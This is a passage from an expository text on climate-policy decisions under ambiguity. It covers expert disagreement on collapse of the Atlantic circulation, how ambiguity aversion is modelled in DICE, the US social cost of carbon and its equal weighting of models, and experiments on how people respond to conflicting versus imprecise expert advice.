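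For a study published in 2007, Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues interviewed twelve leading climate scientists. They asked how likely it was that warming by 2100 would cause the current to collapse, meaning lose more than 90% of its strength, or make a collapse unavoidable. Of the eleven who answered, three saw no chance of a collapse.

| Warming between 2000 and 2100 | Answers |
|---|---|
| 2°C | Four scientists gave 5% or more |
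| 4°C | Three gave 40% or more |
| 6°C | Two gave 90%, four gave 50% or more, and six gave 10% or more |

For 6°C, the average of these answers is between 27% and 44%. A planner using the worst-case rule would act on 90%. Under the alpha rule, she would act on 90% times alpha, because the most optimistic scientists say zero. Berger and colleagues weight the scientists equally because they have no information about who is better qualified. Zickfeld's team had warned against treating the interviews as a poll, because an outlier may be right even when the other scientists agree.

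Berger and colleagues fitted a curve to each scientist's answers and put the curves into DICE. In their version, people learn in 2100 whether the circulation has collapsed. If it has, the economy loses 20% of its output from then on, in addition to DICE's ordinary damages. They call the 20% speculative. It comes from the average loss, about 20%, in a historical study of economic disasters that each reduced output by at least 10%.

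The planner has a relative risk aversion of *ρ* and a separate aversion, *µ*, to differences between the scientists' models. She is neutral towards ambiguity when *µ* equals *ρ*, averse to it when *µ* is higher, and attracted to it when *µ* is lower. A *µ* of 10 is close to the 12 that follows from Millner and colleagues' main assumptions.

| *ρ* | *µ* | Attitude to ambiguity | Emissions, 2010–2100 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | Social cost of carbon in 2015 | Warming by 2100 |
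|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | | | 3,813 | $17.7 | 3.1°C |
| 0 | 0 | Neutral | 3,301 | $20.4 | 2.91°C |
| 1 | 1 | Neutral | 3,230 | $20.8 | 2.89°C |
| 1 | 10 | Averse | 3,096 | $21.5 | 2.84°C |
| 4 | 0 | Attracted | 3,045 | $21.8 | 2.82°C |
| 4 | 10 | Averse | 2,799 | $23.2 | 2.73°C |
| 10 | 10 | Neutral | 2,195 | $27.0 | 2.50°C |

The social cost of carbon rises from $17.7 to $27.0, but none of this increase comes from ambiguity aversion, because the planner in the last row is neutral towards ambiguity. Adding the catastrophe accounts for $2.7 of the increase, and her general aversion to risk accounts for the rest. With a *ρ* of 4, raising *µ* from 0 to 10 cuts emissions by 246 billion tonnes, or 8%, but roughly half of that cut comes from removing her initial liking for ambiguity.

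The cleanest comparison is between the two rows with a *ρ* of 1, where ambiguity aversion raises the social cost of carbon from $20.8 to $21.5 and cuts emissions by 4%. These effects are modest, although Berger and colleagues conclude that model uncertainty raises abatement significantly.

One reason is that the planner avoids the temperatures at which the scientists disagree most. She limits warming to 2.84°C above the 1900 temperature, or about 2.1°C above the 2000 temperature. At 2°C, only four of the eleven scientists gave a collapse a chance of 5% or more. At the temperature she chooses, the average probability of a collapse is 6.2%, and she acts as if it were 7.2%.

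### Why the shape of the disagreement matters most

Berger and colleagues separated two ways in which ambiguity aversion can change abatement. They first set *ρ* to 1, which makes absolute ambiguity aversion constant, so any effect has to come from how the disagreement changes with warming. The scientists' curves diverge as the world gets hotter, so a planner who gives extra weight to the pessimists acts on a curve that is both higher and steeper than the average. Because the curve is steeper, she gains more from each tenth of a degree she prevents.

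They then made up three parallel curves, so the disagreement was the same at every temperature. With these curves, abatement could change only if the planner's aversion varied with how well off she expected to be. Even with a *µ* of 20 and *ρ* at 0.1, 1 or 4, the probabilities she acted on were almost indistinguishable.

An approximation from the smooth ambiguity model explains the difference. If *D* is the utility lost in a collapse, the planner's penalty for disagreement is about

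½ × *A* × *D*² × *σ*²,

where *A* is her absolute ambiguity aversion and *σ*² is the degree of model disagreement. Suppose abatement cuts the average chance of a collapse from 35% to 3%. With a loss of 20%, *A* falls by only about 6% if *ρ* is 0.1, and rises by about 30% if *ρ* is 4. Meanwhile, *σ*² can fall almost to zero. On the scientists' own answers it is at least 0.10 at 6°C, which is a standard deviation of more than 30 percentage points.

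The test with parallel curves exaggerates the contrast because the invented curves have a *σ*² of less than 0.004, a small fraction of the real disagreement at high temperatures. A wider gap would have increased the effect of attitude. But the full DICE runs support the same conclusion. When *ρ* is 4, the planner's attitude alone would lead her to abate less, yet a higher *µ* still makes her abate more.

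Some of the narrowing occurs because Berger and colleagues assume that there is no chance of a collapse without further warming, so the curves have to meet at zero further warming. Disagreement will also vanish for any other catastrophe that every camp thinks full abatement would prevent. It could persist for a threshold that the world may already have crossed, because the camps might disagree about whether abatement would still help.

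Berger and colleagues also varied the main assumptions, with *ρ* at 4. The last column shows how much raising *µ* from 0 to 10 reduces emissions.

| Assumption changed | Social cost of carbon, *µ* = 10 | Cut in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| None | $23.2 | 8.1% |
| Collapse costs 10% of output | $19.6 | 1.3% |
| Collapse costs 30% of output | $30.0 | 19.8% |
| Climate sensitivity of 1.5°C | $8.5 | 2.4% |
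| Climate sensitivity of 4.5°C | $42.5 | 9.6% |
| Utility discount rate of 0.1% | $83.0 | 10.3% |
| Utility discount rate of 3% | $9.1 | 3.3% |

The effect of *µ* depends so strongly on the size of the loss because the penalty rises with the square of *D*. At a *ρ* of 4, losing 30% of output reduces utility by about five times as much as losing 10%. The effect of *µ* is also larger if the collapse could come in 2075 and smaller if it could come only in 2125.

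A higher *µ* reduces emissions in every row. But changing the discount rate alone moves the social cost of carbon from $9 to $83, and changing the assumed loss moves it from about $20 to $30. The study treats both as known, so the planner's aversion applies only to the dispute about the ocean.

### Ambiguous tipping points and the carbon tax

In *Ambiguous tipping points*, Lemoine and Traeger (2016) modeled a planner who chooses policy anew in each period and anticipates her later choices. She can therefore respond to news along the way, unlike a planner who learns what has happened only in 2100. They identified two ways in which aversion to ambiguity about a tipping point affects the best policy. One arises because abatement changes the chance of tipping, and the other because the value of abatement differs before and after tipping.

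In a simplified version, let *q* be the chance of tipping, *V*₀ the value of the future if the climate doesn't tip, and *V*₁ its value if it does. The benefit of a little more abatement is then

−*q*′(*V*₀ − *V*₁) + (1 − *q*)*V*₀′ + *qV*₁′,

where a prime marks the change brought about by that abatement. The first term is the gain from making tipping less likely. The other two are the gains from a cooler climate in each case. An averse planner uses the distorted weights, which raise *q*. They also raise the first term if the pessimistic camps think abatement reduces the chance of tipping faster.

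Suppose tipping has a 10% chance and would cause a loss of 200 points, and that a unit of abatement lowers this chance by half a percentage point. The unit is also worth 5 points if the climate doesn't tip and 8 if it does. Its total expected benefit is 6.3 points. Now suppose the distorted weights raise the chance of tipping to 14% and the reduction to 0.6 percentage points. The benefit rises to 6.6 points, about 5% more. If abatement were worth only 2 points after tipping, because the worst damage had already happened, the distortion would raise the benefit by just over 1%.

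Lemoine and Traeger calculate that ambiguity aversion raises the optimal carbon tax only slightly. In *Pricing an Unknown Climate*, Jensen and Traeger (2022) describe that study as a test of whether abrupt changes would make ambiguity aversion matter more than it does when damage builds up smoothly. In Jensen and Traeger's version of DICE, the disputed quantity is climate sensitivity, and the planner updates her beliefs each year as she observes the temperature. They find that ambiguity aversion hardly changes the carbon tax along the optimal path.

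Jensen and Traeger attribute the large effects reported in many earlier studies to two choices. Some studies fixed the policy in advance, as Millner and colleagues did. Others used the worst case, which amounts to infinite aversion. Jensen and Traeger include robust control in this second group, but only its strictest version, in which the imaginary opponent faces no penalty, belongs there.

They also say that looking ahead to later decisions reduces the penalty for ambiguity. Gradual learning can reduce this penalty surprisingly strongly. Suppose one camp's model gives a policy a value of 100, the other's gives it 60, and the two models have equal weight. If the planner learns all at once which camp is right, the policy's certainty equivalent at *k* = 0.02 is 76.1, almost 4 points below the average of 80.

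Suppose instead that she learns over many years before the outcome arrives, and that each year's observation points to the right camp only 60% of the time. After the first observation she values the policy at 84 or 76. Most of that gap is due to chance, because the first camp expects her valuation to average 80.8 and the second expects 79.2. Her ambiguity aversion applies only to the difference between these two expectations. The total penalty over all the years is less than 0.2 points. Both of the measures Millner and colleagues used as bounds would give 76.1 here, so the policy's value under gradual learning need not fall between them.

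The length of the time step therefore affects the answer. Ten years of temperatures give more information about climate sensitivity than one year does, so a planner who applies *φ* once a decade will face a larger penalty than one who applies it every year, even if both use the same science and the same *φ*. A modeller may choose the time step for convenience without realising that it partly determines how much disagreement matters.

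Two other features of Jensen and Traeger's calculation help keep the effect small. The first is DICE's mild damage function, with which Millner and colleagues also found little effect. The second is a normal distribution for climate sensitivity, with a mean of 3°C and a variance of 3. Jensen and Traeger chose it for ease of calculation, although they note that most estimates have fatter tails. Under their distribution, the chance of a sensitivity above 8°C is only about 0.2%.

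They also find that ambiguity aversion has a more noticeable, though still not dominant, effect on the social cost of carbon when the atmosphere contains far more carbon dioxide than it would under the best policy. This matters because governments may not follow the best policy. A ministry that expects the rest of the world to keep emitting can't assume the temperature will stay in the range where the camps roughly agree.

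### Rival carbon, temperature and damage models

Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2022), in *Climate Change Uncertainty Spillover in the Macroeconomy*, allow for disagreement at three stages at once. Carbon models predict how much of today's emissions will remain in the atmosphere, temperature models predict how much warming that carbon will cause, and damage functions predict the economic loss. The rival models for the first two stages come from geoscience. The planner evaluates her policy against an imaginary opponent, who can shift weight towards the models that make it look worst but incurs a penalty of the kind described earlier for doing so.

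An example with invented losses shows how the stages interact. A planner pairs each of two temperature models with each of two damage functions and gives each of the four combinations a weight of 25%.

| | Mild damages | Steep damages |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C of warming | 2 | 4 |
| 4°C of warming | 8 | 40 |

The average loss is 13.5. With a penalty of 20 times the relative entropy (*k* = 0.05), the opponent gives the worst combination 66% of the weight, and the average under the distorted weights rises to 28.1. The average rises to 18.6 if the opponent can change only the weights on the temperature models, and to 16.9 if it can change only those on the damage functions.

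By this measure, temperature is the more important dispute, since it adds 5.1 points and damages add 3.4. Together they add 14.6 points, far more than the sum of 8.5, because steep damages matter mainly if the world gets hot. The opponent's distorted weights also link the two questions, which the planner had treated as independent, so that 4°C of warming has a probability of 86% if damages are steep and 57% if they are mild. Which source of uncertainty dominates the social cost of carbon may therefore depend on which others the planner is also worried about.

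According to Jensen and Traeger, ambiguity about climate sensitivity and damages raised the social cost of carbon by an economically significant amount in an earlier model by Barnett, Brock and Hansen (2020). The planner in that study didn't learn over time, so her caution about each model never faded. This is one reason the result differs from Jensen and Traeger's.

*Multiple climate ambiguities and optimal carbon emission abatement decisions*, the publisher KeAi's account of a study by Peixin Liu and colleagues, reports that aversion to ambiguity about climate sensitivity or damages increases abatement, while aversion to ambiguity about the cost of abatement reduces it. The finding about cost fits the earlier example, in which one camp expected abatement to be ruinously expensive, but the study by Berger and colleagues includes no such camp.

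### How little is known about damage at high temperatures

All these calculations need a damage function, or at least an assumed loss, and the evidence for either is weak. Heal and Millner point out that climate scientists can test their models against a record going back hundreds of thousands of years, whereas today's forms of economic activity are at most a few hundred years old and have existed only in an unusually stable climate. They wrote in 2017 that researchers had estimated separate effects on coasts, crops, health, crime and worker productivity, but that nobody had systematically added up the global damage.

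Modellers followed Nordhaus in assuming that losses rise roughly with the square of warming. Heal and Millner find no theoretical or empirical justification for this assumption, which largely determines the estimated cost of extreme warming. Published damage estimates vary widely. Berger and colleagues cite the Stern Review, a British government report, which put the loss of income per person in 2200 at between 2.9% and 35.2% in a scenario of severe climate change.

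Economists have tried to fill the gap by studying how output responds to unusually warm years. Heal and Millner warn that these estimates use about fifty years of data from a nearly stable climate, so they are at best a hint of what would happen if the climate itself changed. A single hot year may do less harm than a permanently hotter climate, because countries can draw on savings and stockpiles, or more harm, because people haven't had time to adapt.

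Newer estimates have widened the disagreement. In 2024 the economists Adrien Bilal and Diego Känzig estimated that 1°C of warming reduces world output by 12%. In the version of DICE that Berger and colleagues used, warming from 1 to 2°C reduces it by about 0.8%. Bilal and Känzig used changes in global temperature, whereas most earlier studies had used national temperatures.

Also in 2024, *Nature* published a study by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, which projected that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within about 25 years. Critics then showed that faulty data for Uzbekistan had strongly influenced the results. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss in 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Kotz and his colleagues retracted the paper in December 2025.

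A ministry that had included this study in its set of estimates would have had to change its figures twice. Suppose its other two estimates of the loss in 2100 were 5% and 10%.

| Third estimate | Average with equal weights | Highest loss |
|---|---|---|
| 62%, as published | 25.7% | 62% |
| 23%, without Uzbekistan | 12.7% | 23% |
| None, after the retraction | 7.5% | 10% |

Both columns fall sharply, but the figure for a ministry that planned for the worst case would have dropped by 52 points, compared with 18 for one that averaged. When there are only a few damage estimates, one mistake has a large effect under either rule.

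The retraction gave the ministry a good reason to remove an estimate, because the data were faulty whether or not officials liked the result. But the worst-case rule gives people who want to change the policy more reason to look for faults in the highest estimate than in the lower ones. If the 5% figure had also rested on faulty data, correcting it to 8% would not have changed the highest loss, so those people would have left that error alone.

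## Official practice: equal weights in the United States social cost of carbon

United States agencies needed a figure for climate damage before economists agreed on one, so they averaged differing estimates. An executive order requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of major regulations, and from 2010 they used a common social cost of carbon to do this. If a refrigerator standard would prevent a million tonnes of emissions in 2010, the agency applied a central value of $21 per tonne and counted $21 million as a benefit.

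The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon's *Technical Support Document* (2010) explains where the $21 came from. The group included twelve federal bodies, among them the Treasury and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). They chose the models DICE, FUND and PAGE because researchers often cited them and because more detailed models did not convert physical effects into money.

### Common inputs and equal weights

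The group ran all three models with the same inputs, so that they would differ mainly in how they handled the climate and its damages. For climate sensitivity, it used one probability curve in place of the many in the literature, so the model runs left out the disagreement that Millner and colleagues treated as ambiguity. It fitted four candidate curves to the IPCC's 2007 assessment, each with a median of 3°C and a two-thirds chance of a value between 2 and 4.5°C. It chose the one with the fattest upper tail, which has a 95th percentile of 7.1°C, compared with 5.2 to 6.0°C for the other three. The group preferred this curve because it was the only one derived from a theory of how the climate responds, and because its upper tail was close to the average of 21 earlier studies.

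The other common inputs were five scenarios for population, income and emissions, and three discount rates. The group left everything else as the developers had set it, including the damage functions. It ran each model to the year 2300, ran it again with a little extra carbon, and discounted the difference in damages. It did 10,000 runs for each combination of the three models, five scenarios and three discount rates, which produced 45 probability distributions.

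The group thought 45 distributions were too many for a regulatory analysis, so for each discount rate it pooled the 15 distributions with equal weights and published the average. Its stated reason was that, with equal weights, "no integrated assessment model or socioeconomic scenario is given greater weight than another", which describes equal weighting but doesn't justify it. The closest it came to justifying the choice was saying that it had considered giving the scenarios probabilities but had too little information to do so rigorously.

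It did not average over discount rates, because the literature had no consensus on the right rate. The table shows each model's mean and the published average, in 2007 dollars per tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2010.

| Discount rate | DICE | PAGE | FUND | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.0 | 6.5 | −1.3 | 4.7 |
| 3% | 28.3 | 29.8 | 6.0 | 21.4 |
| 2.5% | 42.2 | 49.3 | 13.6 | 35.1 |

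The central value of $21 is the average across the models at a 3% discount rate, but no model gives a figure near it. DICE and PAGE almost agree, and FUND's figure is far lower. FUND assumes a lot of adaptation, counts the benefit to crops from extra carbon dioxide, and leaves out catastrophes. At a 5% discount rate, its mean is negative, so an extra tonne of emissions counts as a small benefit.

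### What the other rules would have given

Equal weighting is neutral towards ambiguity, so the published figure would have been the same if all three models had given $21.4. The group's method is also neutral towards risk because it averages dollars rather than utilities, so the spread of the pooled distribution does not affect the figure either. The group noted that, under federal guidance, analysts were generally to assume risk neutrality.

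The worst-case rule ranks policies, and an agency chooses whether to adopt a regulation, so the rule's answer cannot be read off the table as $29.8. Suppose a standard costs $20 for each tonne it prevents, and treat dollars as utility. Its net benefit per tonne is $8.3 under DICE, $9.8 under PAGE and −$14.0 under FUND. The average is $1.4, so an agency using equal weights would adopt the standard.

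If the ministry applies the worst-case rule to these net benefits, it rejects the standard, because the standard's lowest figure is −$14.0 and doing nothing scores zero under every model. This seems perverse for a rule that is supposed to make people cautious. It happens because a regulatory analysis measures each option against the status quo, which makes the status quo look free of ambiguity even though the models disagree about how bad the future will be if nothing changes.

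The ministry could instead compare total welfare under each model. The models share the same economic scenarios, so total welfare is lowest under the model with the most climate damage. A single standard is too small to change which model that is, so the ministry would compare the standard's cost with that model's price. That model would probably be DICE or PAGE. According to the National Academies' *Valuing Climate Damages* (2017), later versions of both gave yearly damages in 2100 four times as large as FUND's for the same warming and economy.

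If PAGE gives the lowest total welfare and FUND the highest, the alpha rule implies a price of 6.0 + 23.8*α*. The next table shows the highest cost per tonne at which a standard would pass.

| Rule | Highest acceptable cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| Equal weights | $21.4 |
| Worst case, comparing total welfare | $29.8 |
| Alpha rule with *α* = 0.8, comparing total welfare | $25.0 |
| Alpha rule with *α* = 0.5, comparing total welfare | $17.9 |
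| Worst case, comparing net benefits | $6.0 |

An alpha of about 0.65 gives the same price as equal weights. The smooth ambiguity model would give a price between $21.4 and $29.8. For example, the price would be $24.4 if the distorted weights reduced FUND's share from a third to a fifth and divided the rest equally.

With total welfare, going from no ambiguity aversion to the most extreme kind raises the price by $8.4. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2.5% raises the average by $13.7. The government's choice of discount rates mattered more than its choice of equal weights, at least with these three models.

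### The 95th percentile figure

The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon also published a fourth value, the 95th percentile of the pooled distribution at a 3% discount rate, which was $64.9 for 2010. The group says it included this value largely because people may be willing to pay more to avoid unlikely but severe damage than an average implies. A regulation whose benefits exceed its costs at $65 but not at $21 therefore deserves a closer look.

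The pooled 95th percentile of $64.9 is a poor measure of how far the models disagree, because a single model that everybody trusted could have produced the same figure. If each model had been certain of its own mean, the pool would have contained only the values $6.0, $28.3 and $29.8, and its 95th percentile would have been $29.8. The remaining $35.1 comes from uncertainty within the models. PAGE contributes most of it, with a 95th percentile averaging over $110 across the five scenarios, compared with less than $60 for DICE and about $35 for FUND.

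The worst-case rule's price is the highest average among the models, so it is also not the same measure as the 95th percentile of all their runs. The 95th percentile doesn't reflect how bad the top 5% of outcomes are. The most extreme run gave a social cost of $66,116 per tonne, which added 44 cents to the average over 150,000 runs, but the 95th percentile would have been the same if that run had given $1,000.

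The group urged agencies to consider all four values but gave no rule for combining them, so each agency had to decide for itself how cautious to be.

### The National Academies' review

The working group later asked the National Academies how to update the method. The Academies' committee objected mainly to averaging finished estimates from separate models. Even with the same climate sensitivity, the three models responded to emissions in significantly different ways. The committee found that these differences came from choices the developers had made without coordinating. It accepted that the differences would be informative if they systematically represented scientists' uncertainty about how the climate works.

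The three models are a poor substitute for a survey of experts. DICE began as William Nordhaus's project, PAGE as Chris Hope's and FUND as Richard Tol's. Nobody selected them to represent the range of professional opinion, and a weight of one third on FUND doesn't mean that a third of economists agreed with it.

The three models are not independent either. The National Academies found that, in the versions then in use, PAGE's economic damages drew on a review of earlier versions of DICE, PAGE, FUND and a fourth model, and its sea-level rise figures drew on a study that had used FUND. DICE's developer had rescaled its damages using a literature survey that included results from earlier versions of the three models. An error in one model could therefore pass into the others, and averaging would partly count it twice.

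The committee recommended a single framework with one module for population, income and emissions, one for the climate, one for damages and one for discounting. Specialists could then assess the module they understood, and analysts would represent uncertainty in each module.

Suppose one model assumes that a tonne causes 1 unit of warming and that each unit costs $10, while another assumes 2 units at $20 each. Their prices are $10 and $40, which average $25. Now suppose climate scientists establish that the first model is right about warming, but damages remain disputed. In a modular framework, analysts would use 1 unit of warming and average only the damages per unit, for a price of $15. Averaging the two prices would still give $25, with half the weight on a warming estimate that scientists have rejected.

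Analysts using the modules still need weights, because they must assign probabilities within each one. For quantities with little data, the committee recommended asking experts for their probabilities in a structured way. It also warned that separate modules could miss feedbacks, such as climate damage that slows growth and so reduces emissions.

The National Academies committee considered the worst-case rule and a rule that puts subjective weights on several probability distributions. It noted that such rules can accommodate ambiguity aversion and do not require analysts to settle on one distribution, but that the results can depend on which distributions are included. The committee kept to expected value mainly for consistency, because agencies add the social cost of carbon to other costs and benefits calculated as expected values. It thought other rules might be relevant to larger choices,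 such as setting a carbon tax or a national cap on emissions.

This is a good argument for a single regulation, but agencies use the same number in hundreds of them. If FUND's low figure is wrong, every decision based on the average errs in the same direction. The 2010 document limited the social cost of carbon to policies with a small effect on global emissions. Each regulation may meet that condition, but the government's total exposure to an error in the number is still substantial.

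### From the 2021 interim values to three damage modules

The first Trump administration disbanded the group in March 2017, two months after the committee reported. President Biden re-established it in January 2021, and in February the group issued interim values using the old method, with discount rates of 2.5, 3 and 5% and a 95th percentile figure at 3%. The central value for emissions in 2020 was $51 in 2020 dollars, compared with $26.3 in 2007 dollars in the 2010 document. Part of the increase is due to inflation and the rest to newer versions of the three models. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon (2015) had already adopted new versions while keeping the four-value format.

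EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023), which accompanied a rule on emissions from oil and gas operations, replaced DICE, FUND and PAGE. In its questions to peer reviewers about the draft, EPA (2023) said it had followed the National Academies' near-term recommendations on economic and emissions projections, climate modelling, discounting and uncertainty. In EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), one reviewer, Maureen Cropper, agreed that the agency had adopted all of the near-term recommendations and called the report a "huge advance". She had co-chaired the committee that made them, so her review is better evidence that EPA followed the recommendations than that they were right.

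For damages, the agency went back to equal weights. *The Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, a public guide to reproducing the estimates, explains that the estimates come from three equally weighted damage modules. One adds up damages by sector for areas smaller than countries, another adds them up by sector for each country, and the third statistically summarizes published estimates of global damage. All three use the same projections and the same climate model, so they differ only in how they estimate damages.

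The agency used discount rates of 1.5%, 2% and 2.5%, with 2% as the central rate, according to the online calculator *Calculating the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*. For emissions in 2020, these rates gave values of $340, $190 and $120 respectively. At 2%, all three damage modules gave figures close to $190, so replacing equal weights with the worst-case rule would have changed the central value very little. In 2010, the same replacement would have raised the central value by 39%.

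That agreement would be more reassuring if the modules were more independent. They share every input except damages, and none of them fully accounts for catastrophes. Guarding against something they all leave out calls for one of the methods for misspecification rather than ambiguity aversion.

### Federal policy since 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14154, *Unleashing American Energy*, which again disbanded the interagency group and withdrew its estimates. The order described the social cost of carbon as poorly grounded in science and lacking a basis in legislation, and directed the EPA to consider eliminating it from federal permitting and regulatory decisions. Until the EPA issued guidance, other agencies were to follow a 2003 White House circular when choosing discount rates and deciding whether to count damage abroad.

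Counting only damage within the United States changes the estimate more than any of the decision rules does. The Interagency Working Group on Social Cost of Carbon put the domestic share at 7 to 23% of the global total, a range it called highly speculative. At those shares, the central value for 2010 would fall from $21.40 to between $1.50 and $4.90. The National Academies warned that an accurate domestic figure would also have to include the effects on Americans of damage elsewhere, for example through trade and migration, and that the models did not fully capture these effects.

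In May 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to stop putting a money value on greenhouse gas emissions unless a statute plainly required it, and even then to do no more than the statute required. This has been federal policy since then.

Leaving the social cost of carbon out of a cost-benefit total has the same effect as setting it to zero. At a discount rate of 3%, every model the group used in 2010 had a mean above zero, though FUND's mean was below zero at 5%. At a price of zero, a standard that costs $20 for each tonne of emissions it prevents would pass only if its other benefits, such as lower fuel bills, covered the whole cost.

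## Experiments: conflicting experts against imprecise ones

The three models behind the 2010 social cost of carbon each gave a precise average, and the averages conflicted. A panel of economists might instead have agreed on one wide range. A ministry would be unsure of the right price in both cases, but the experts contradict one another only in the first.

Suppose a town would lose 100 points in a flood and can protect itself for 25. In one case, two experts each say that the chance of a flood is between 10% and 30%, which researchers call imprecision. In the other, one expert says 10% and the other says 30%, which they call conflict. Under the worst-case rule, the town acts on 30% in both cases and protects itself. The alpha rule also treats the cases alike, because it uses only the lowest and highest probabilities. A town that used the midpoint or the average would act on 20% in both cases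 and do nothing.

The smooth ambiguity model can treat conflict and imprecision differently, because under imprecision the town has to spread its weights over the range the experts agree on. If it thinks every value from 10% to 30% is equally likely, the variance is a third of the variance when it splits the weight between the two ends. At *k* = 0.05, the risk of a flood is as bad as a sure loss of 20.8 points under imprecision and 22.4 under conflict. The town is more cautious under conflict only because the weights are more spread out, not because it trusts experts less when they disagree.

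### Insurers and conflicting advice

Smithson (1999), in *Conflict aversion*, reported three studies in which people generally preferred two sources that gave the same vague message to two equally believable sources that contradicted each other, a preference he called conflict aversion. Participants also found the conflicting sources less credible. However, the preference was marked only when the outcome was good. When the outcome was bad, people split almost evenly, and when a bad outcome was likely, they tended to prefer conflict. These exceptions matter for policy because governments mostly ask experts about bad outcomes.

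Cabantous (2007), in *Ambiguity Aversion in the Field of Insurance*, surveyed 78 members of the French Institute of Actuaries. They charged more when the probability of a loss was ambiguous than when it was known, and even more when the ambiguity came from conflict between experts rather than imprecision.

Cabantous, Hilton and colleagues (2011), in *Is Imprecise Knowledge Better than Conflicting Expertise?*, tried to repeat the result with 80 insurance professionals in the United States, nearly two thirds of them actuaries. Each imagined working for a company that insured 1,000 homes against flood, hurricane or fire, with a claim of $100,000 for each damaged home. Two risk-modelling firms either both estimated the yearly chance of damage at 1%, both gave a range of 0.5% to 2%, or disagreed, with one estimating 0.5% and the other 2%. The insurers then named the lowest premium they would charge,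 before administrative costs. The table shows how much more they charged when the firms disagreed than when both gave the range.

| Hazard | One-year contract | 20-year contract (yearly premium) |
|---|---|---|
| Flood | +8.5% | +30.4% |
| Hurricane | +13.9% | +16.3% |
| Fire | −8.3% | −29.4% |
| All three | +4.5% | +2.7% |

Only the differences for fire were statistically significant, and they were in the opposite direction from conflict aversion. The test was not very sensitive. Each insurer priced three of the nine combinations of hazard and advice, never the same hazard twice, so each comparison within a hazard compares about 27 people with 27 others.

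On one-year contracts, premiums were 25% higher under imprecision and 30% higher under conflict than for an agreed 1% probability. Averaging may explain part of the increase. The 1% figure is the geometric mean of 0.5% and 2%, but their ordinary average is 1.25%, so an insurer with no dislike of ambiguity could charge 25% more. Cabantous and colleagues try to allow for this by subtracting the expected loss from each premium, but their accepted manuscript gives the average of $500 and $2,000 as $1,125 instead of $1,250, which removes only half of the gap. Averaging cannot explain the median premiums, which were at least 50% higher under ambiguity. It also doesn't affect the comparison between conflict and imprecision, because both use the same two ends of the range.

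### When one expert is certain

Baillon, Cabantous and Wakker (2012), in *Aggregating Imprecise or Conflicting Beliefs*, found a clear difference in the opposite direction. They asked 61 engineering students in Paris to choose between a sure loss and a risk of losing €1,000, and adjusted the sure loss until each student was indifferent. Two experts either agreed on a single probability, agreed on a range 20 percentage points wide, or each named one end of that range.

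When the range was 0 to 20%, the students thought the risk was as bad as a sure loss of €221 under imprecision, €146 when both experts said 10%, and €102 under conflict. Allowing for each student's attitude to known risks, this means they treated the imprecise risk like a known 19% chance and the conflicting one like a known 6% chance. When the range was 80 to 100%, conflict seemed worse than imprecision. The two did not differ significantly for ranges centred on 30%, 50% and 70%.

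Baillon and colleagues suggest that the students gave extra weight to whichever expert sounded certain. When the range is 0 to 20%, one of the conflicting experts says the loss will not happen. To combine 0% and 20% into 6%, a student would have to give that expert 70% of the weight. If this explanation is right, we can infer little from the result about experts who give 10% and 30%, because neither is certain. The effect would matter for the Atlantic circulation, where three of eleven scientists saw no chance of a collapse. Experts who want more influence would also have a reason to hide their doubts.

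A further experiment with 61 students in Rotterdam gave this explanation only slight support. The students again treated an agreed range of 0 to 20% as worse than a conflict between 0% and 20%. This time they also stated their best estimate of the probability. When the experts said 80% and 100%, the average estimate was 91%, barely above the midpoint. When they said 0% and 20%, it did not differ detectably from the midpoint of 10%. The gap for unlikely losses in Rotterdam therefore seems to come mostly from a dislike of imprecision.

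The students in both experiments received a flat fee of €10 or €15, and all their losses were hypothetical. Baillon and colleagues defend this by arguing that it is hard to arrange a real disagreement between experts without deceiving somebody, and ethically doubtful to take students' money. In the Paris experiment, students who faced the same choice twice gave the same answer about 77% of the time. The American insurers' premiums were also hypothetical, and the participants had answered an announcement from their trade associations. A real insurer would have to defend a high premium to customers and a low one to shareholders, and either pressure might be stronger than a mild dislike of conflict between experts.

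The results also differ for likely losses. Smithson's participants tended to prefer conflict when a bad outcome was likely, whereas the Paris students preferred imprecision. One expert's certainty may explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

### Sea levels, lotteries and medical treatments

Benjamin and Budescu (2018), in *The Role of Type and Source of Uncertainty*, moved the comparison to climate projections. They showed 130 students in New York three pairs of expert forecasts for sea-level rise at Californian ports over 50 years. In one pair, one expert predicted 10 inches and the other 40. In another, both predicted 10 to 40 inches. In the third, one predicted 10 to 25 inches and the other 25 to 40. All three pairs have the same midpoint and extremes.

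The students rated the pair of experts who gave precise, conflicting forecasts least favourably. When both experts gave the full range, the students' own estimates stayed closest to the experts' projections. When the experts gave adjoining ranges, the students gave the narrowest ranges of their own, perhaps because they focused on the 25 inches that both experts allowed. It made little difference whether the experts had used the same climate model or different ones, although two experts who interpret one model share its errors.

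A follow-up study varied how much the ranges overlapped. Participants rated ranges that overlapped, or sat one inside the other, much like full agreement, and ranges that only touched or were separate much like conflict. Scientists who publish ranges that are too narrow can therefore make a field look more divided than it is, because ranges that reflected their full uncertainty would have overlapped.

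These students were judging forecasts, not choosing policies. *Divergent attitudes toward ambiguous and conflicting information* (2025) shows how much the type of choice can matter. When participants chose between a small sure sum and a larger uncertain one, it made no difference whether the uncertainty came from conflict or imprecision. When they chose between two lotteries with the same numbers, one conflicting and one imprecise, they overwhelmingly avoided the conflicting one. A ministry nearly always faces the first kind of choice, because it has to choose among several policies using one set of expert reports and can't replace conflicting reports with imprecise ones.

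Conflict can still matter when people see only one kind of uncertainty. In May 2020, 805 Australians compared two hypothetical treatments for COVID-19. One had an agreed success rate of 50%. For the other, two medical experiments were described, and either both gave a range of 35 to 65%, or one gave 35% and the other 65%. People liked the uncertain treatment less when the experiments conflicted. This effect was similar whether the question described patients as cured or as remaining ill, although Smithson had found that this sort of framing mattered a great deal.

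It is also unclear whether the two attitudes are related. *Neural Correlates of Decision-Making Under Ambiguity and Conflict* (2015), a brain-imaging study of simple gambles, reports persistent differences in how people process ambiguous and conflicting information. A person's dislike of one did not predict their dislike of the other. If that holds for officials, a ministry could not use Ellsberg's urns to measure its attitude to ambiguity and then apply the result to a dispute between climate models.

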